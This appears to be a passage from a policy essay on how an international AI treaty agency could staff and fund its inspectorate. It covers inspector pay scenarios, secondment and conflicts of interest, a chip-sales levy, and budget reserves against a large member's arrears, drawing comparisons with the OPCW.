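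In 2022 the OPCW's members relaxed the limit on how long staff can serve so that the secretariat could keep or rehire people with skills it needed, according to C&EN's *Chemical weapons agency gets budget for year ahead* (2022). This is sensible, but a late exception doesn't help if the person has already taken another job.

A seven-year limit on staff service would be too long for some jobs in an AI secretariat and too short for others. An engineer who left the industry seven years ago might not recognise current training methods, but someone who has followed one company's declarations for a decade would notice an odd entry that a newcomer would miss. The secretariat could hire engineers for three years at a time and let analysts, investigators and archivists stay indefinitely.

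A limit on tenure also forces inspectors to look for another employer. Former chemical inspectors can choose from thousands of companies, but AI inspectors with the most valuable skills might have only a handful of potential employers, and they might have inspected all of them.

### What 200 inspectors would cost

Andersson Sundén and colleagues include a warning about staff in their proposal for an AI treaty organization. They say that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at the leading companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, but they give no source for either range. The top figure probably includes company shares, whose value can fall. International salaries are also usually free of national income tax. At a tax rate of 35 percent, $130,000 untaxed is worth about as much as $200,000 before tax, which is still far below $500,000.

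The OPCW spends about $91 million a year. Its roughly 100 inspectors would earn a total of $10.5 million at the middle of that salary range, leaving $80.5 million for laboratories, travel, lawyers, interpreters and everything else. The last column of the table assumes that an AI inspectorate would need the same support spending per inspector, or $161 million for 200 inspectors.

| Pay | 200 salaries | With support |
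|---|---|---|
| $80,000 each | $16 million | $177 million |
| $130,000 each | $26 million | $187 million |
| $130,000 for 160 people, $500,000 for 40 | $41 million | $202 million |
| $500,000 each | $100 million | $261 million |
| $3 million each | $600 million | $761 million |

The support figure is rough because an AI agency would need fewer laboratories and more computers, and it might not run training programmes for member states as the OPCW does.

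A staff that mixes a few highly paid specialists with auditors and ordinary technicians looks affordable. Paying 40 engineers $500,000 instead of $130,000 would raise the agency's total cost by about 8 percent. The whole agency would then cost only a little more than renting the chips for a single training run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs $170 million. Most inspectors wouldn't need high salaries, because auditors and ordinary technicians can scan serial numbers, compare power bills and read job records. The specialists would design the checks, repeat the training runs and look for disguised ones.

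The difficulty is more likely political. Diplomats would have to approve salaries several times their own, and the engineers would earn more than the Director-General. Some good people would come for less. For example, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined Britain's AI Security Institute. But a treaty agency would also have to recruit engineers from China, and its staff could not publish much of what they found.

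### Borrowed engineers and interested ones

If member governments lent the agency its 40 specialists and kept paying them, it would save $20 million a year in salaries. But a borrowed specialist's next promotion would depend on the government that lent him, even if the treaty barred him from taking its instructions. The UN's first inspection commission in Iraq relied heavily on borrowed staff, and the spying scandal of 1999 destroyed what trust remained in it. The commission that replaced it hired its inspectors as UN employees.

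Companies could lend engineers too, which would be worse. An employee of one AI developer should not see another's records and could hardly be neutral about his own company's. Secondment seems best for short technical projects, such as building the software that repeats a training run, where the engineers never handle company files and others can check the code.

Permanent staff would bring conflicts of interest. A senior engineer might own shares worth ten times his new salary in the company he just left, and a finding against that company could reduce their value. The agency should require new inspectors to sell such shares. Some may be unable to sell because the company isn't listed on a stock exchange, so the agency would have to keep them away from that company and its direct competitors. There are so few AI developers that this might leave them very little to inspect.

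Making former inspectors wait before they can join a company they inspected would also cost money. If 15 specialists left each year and the agency paid each of them $500,000 for a one-year wait, the total would be $7.5 million a year. Without that pay, the rule would mostly discourage people from joining the agency, since few engineers can go a year without income.

### When the biggest payer has the most to inspect

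A levy could reduce the agency's dependence on governments. If the world spent $200 billion a year on AI chips, a charge of 0.1 percent would raise $200 million, about the cost of the mixed inspectorate. A few chip makers could collect it with their invoices. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea already pay directly into an international fund that compensates victims of tanker spills. Governments report the quantities but don't handle the money.

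However, a levy would make the agency's income swing with chip sales and give it a reason to oppose limits on them. Members could avoid both problems by fixing the budget first and then dividing it among the year's chips. Preventing government interference would be harder, because a government could pass a law forbidding its companies to pay. The United States never joined the oil fund and set up its own instead.

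Charging each country according to its computing power would make the agency much more dependent on its largest contributor. In the earlier illustration, the United States holds 70 percent of the world's computing power. With a budget of $200 million, it would pay $44 million on the UN scale and $140 million in proportion to computing power. With a reserve of $20 million, a tenth of its budget like the OPCW's, the agency could cover the loss of the US payments for about five and a half months on the UN scale, but for less than two if payments were based on computing power. This assumes the other members paid evenly through the year.

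At the OPCW, American arrears mainly endanger work in other countries. At an AI agency, they could stop the inspections of American companies, which would be the largest part of its work. A delay in Congress would be enough to cause this, even if the government didn't openly break the treaty or intend the result, and lobbyists for the inspected companies would have a reason to encourage one. China could then call it unfair to inspect its data centres while American ones were not inspected, and withhold its own dues.

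Letting large payers use their money as leverage has some merit. The American audit of 2002 found real faults in the OPCW's budgeting, including consistent overestimates of income. Governments that pay little have less reason to look for such faults. But a payer can demand audits and vote against a budget without stopping the inspections. In 2021, members approved the OPCW's budget by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions (The Trench's *OPCW*), and those who voted no still owed their dues.

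An AI treaty should therefore keep a ceiling on any one country's share of the budget, and its reserve should cover at least a full year of the largest share. On the UN scale, that minimum would be $44 million, which members could pay when they join. Each member could also deposit the cost of inspecting its own sites a year in advance, in an account used only for those inspections. If a government then stopped paying, the agency would cut its conferences, training and travel elsewhere before it cut visits to that government's data centres. The members would have to agree to this order of cuts at the start, because a country already in arrears would not vote for it.
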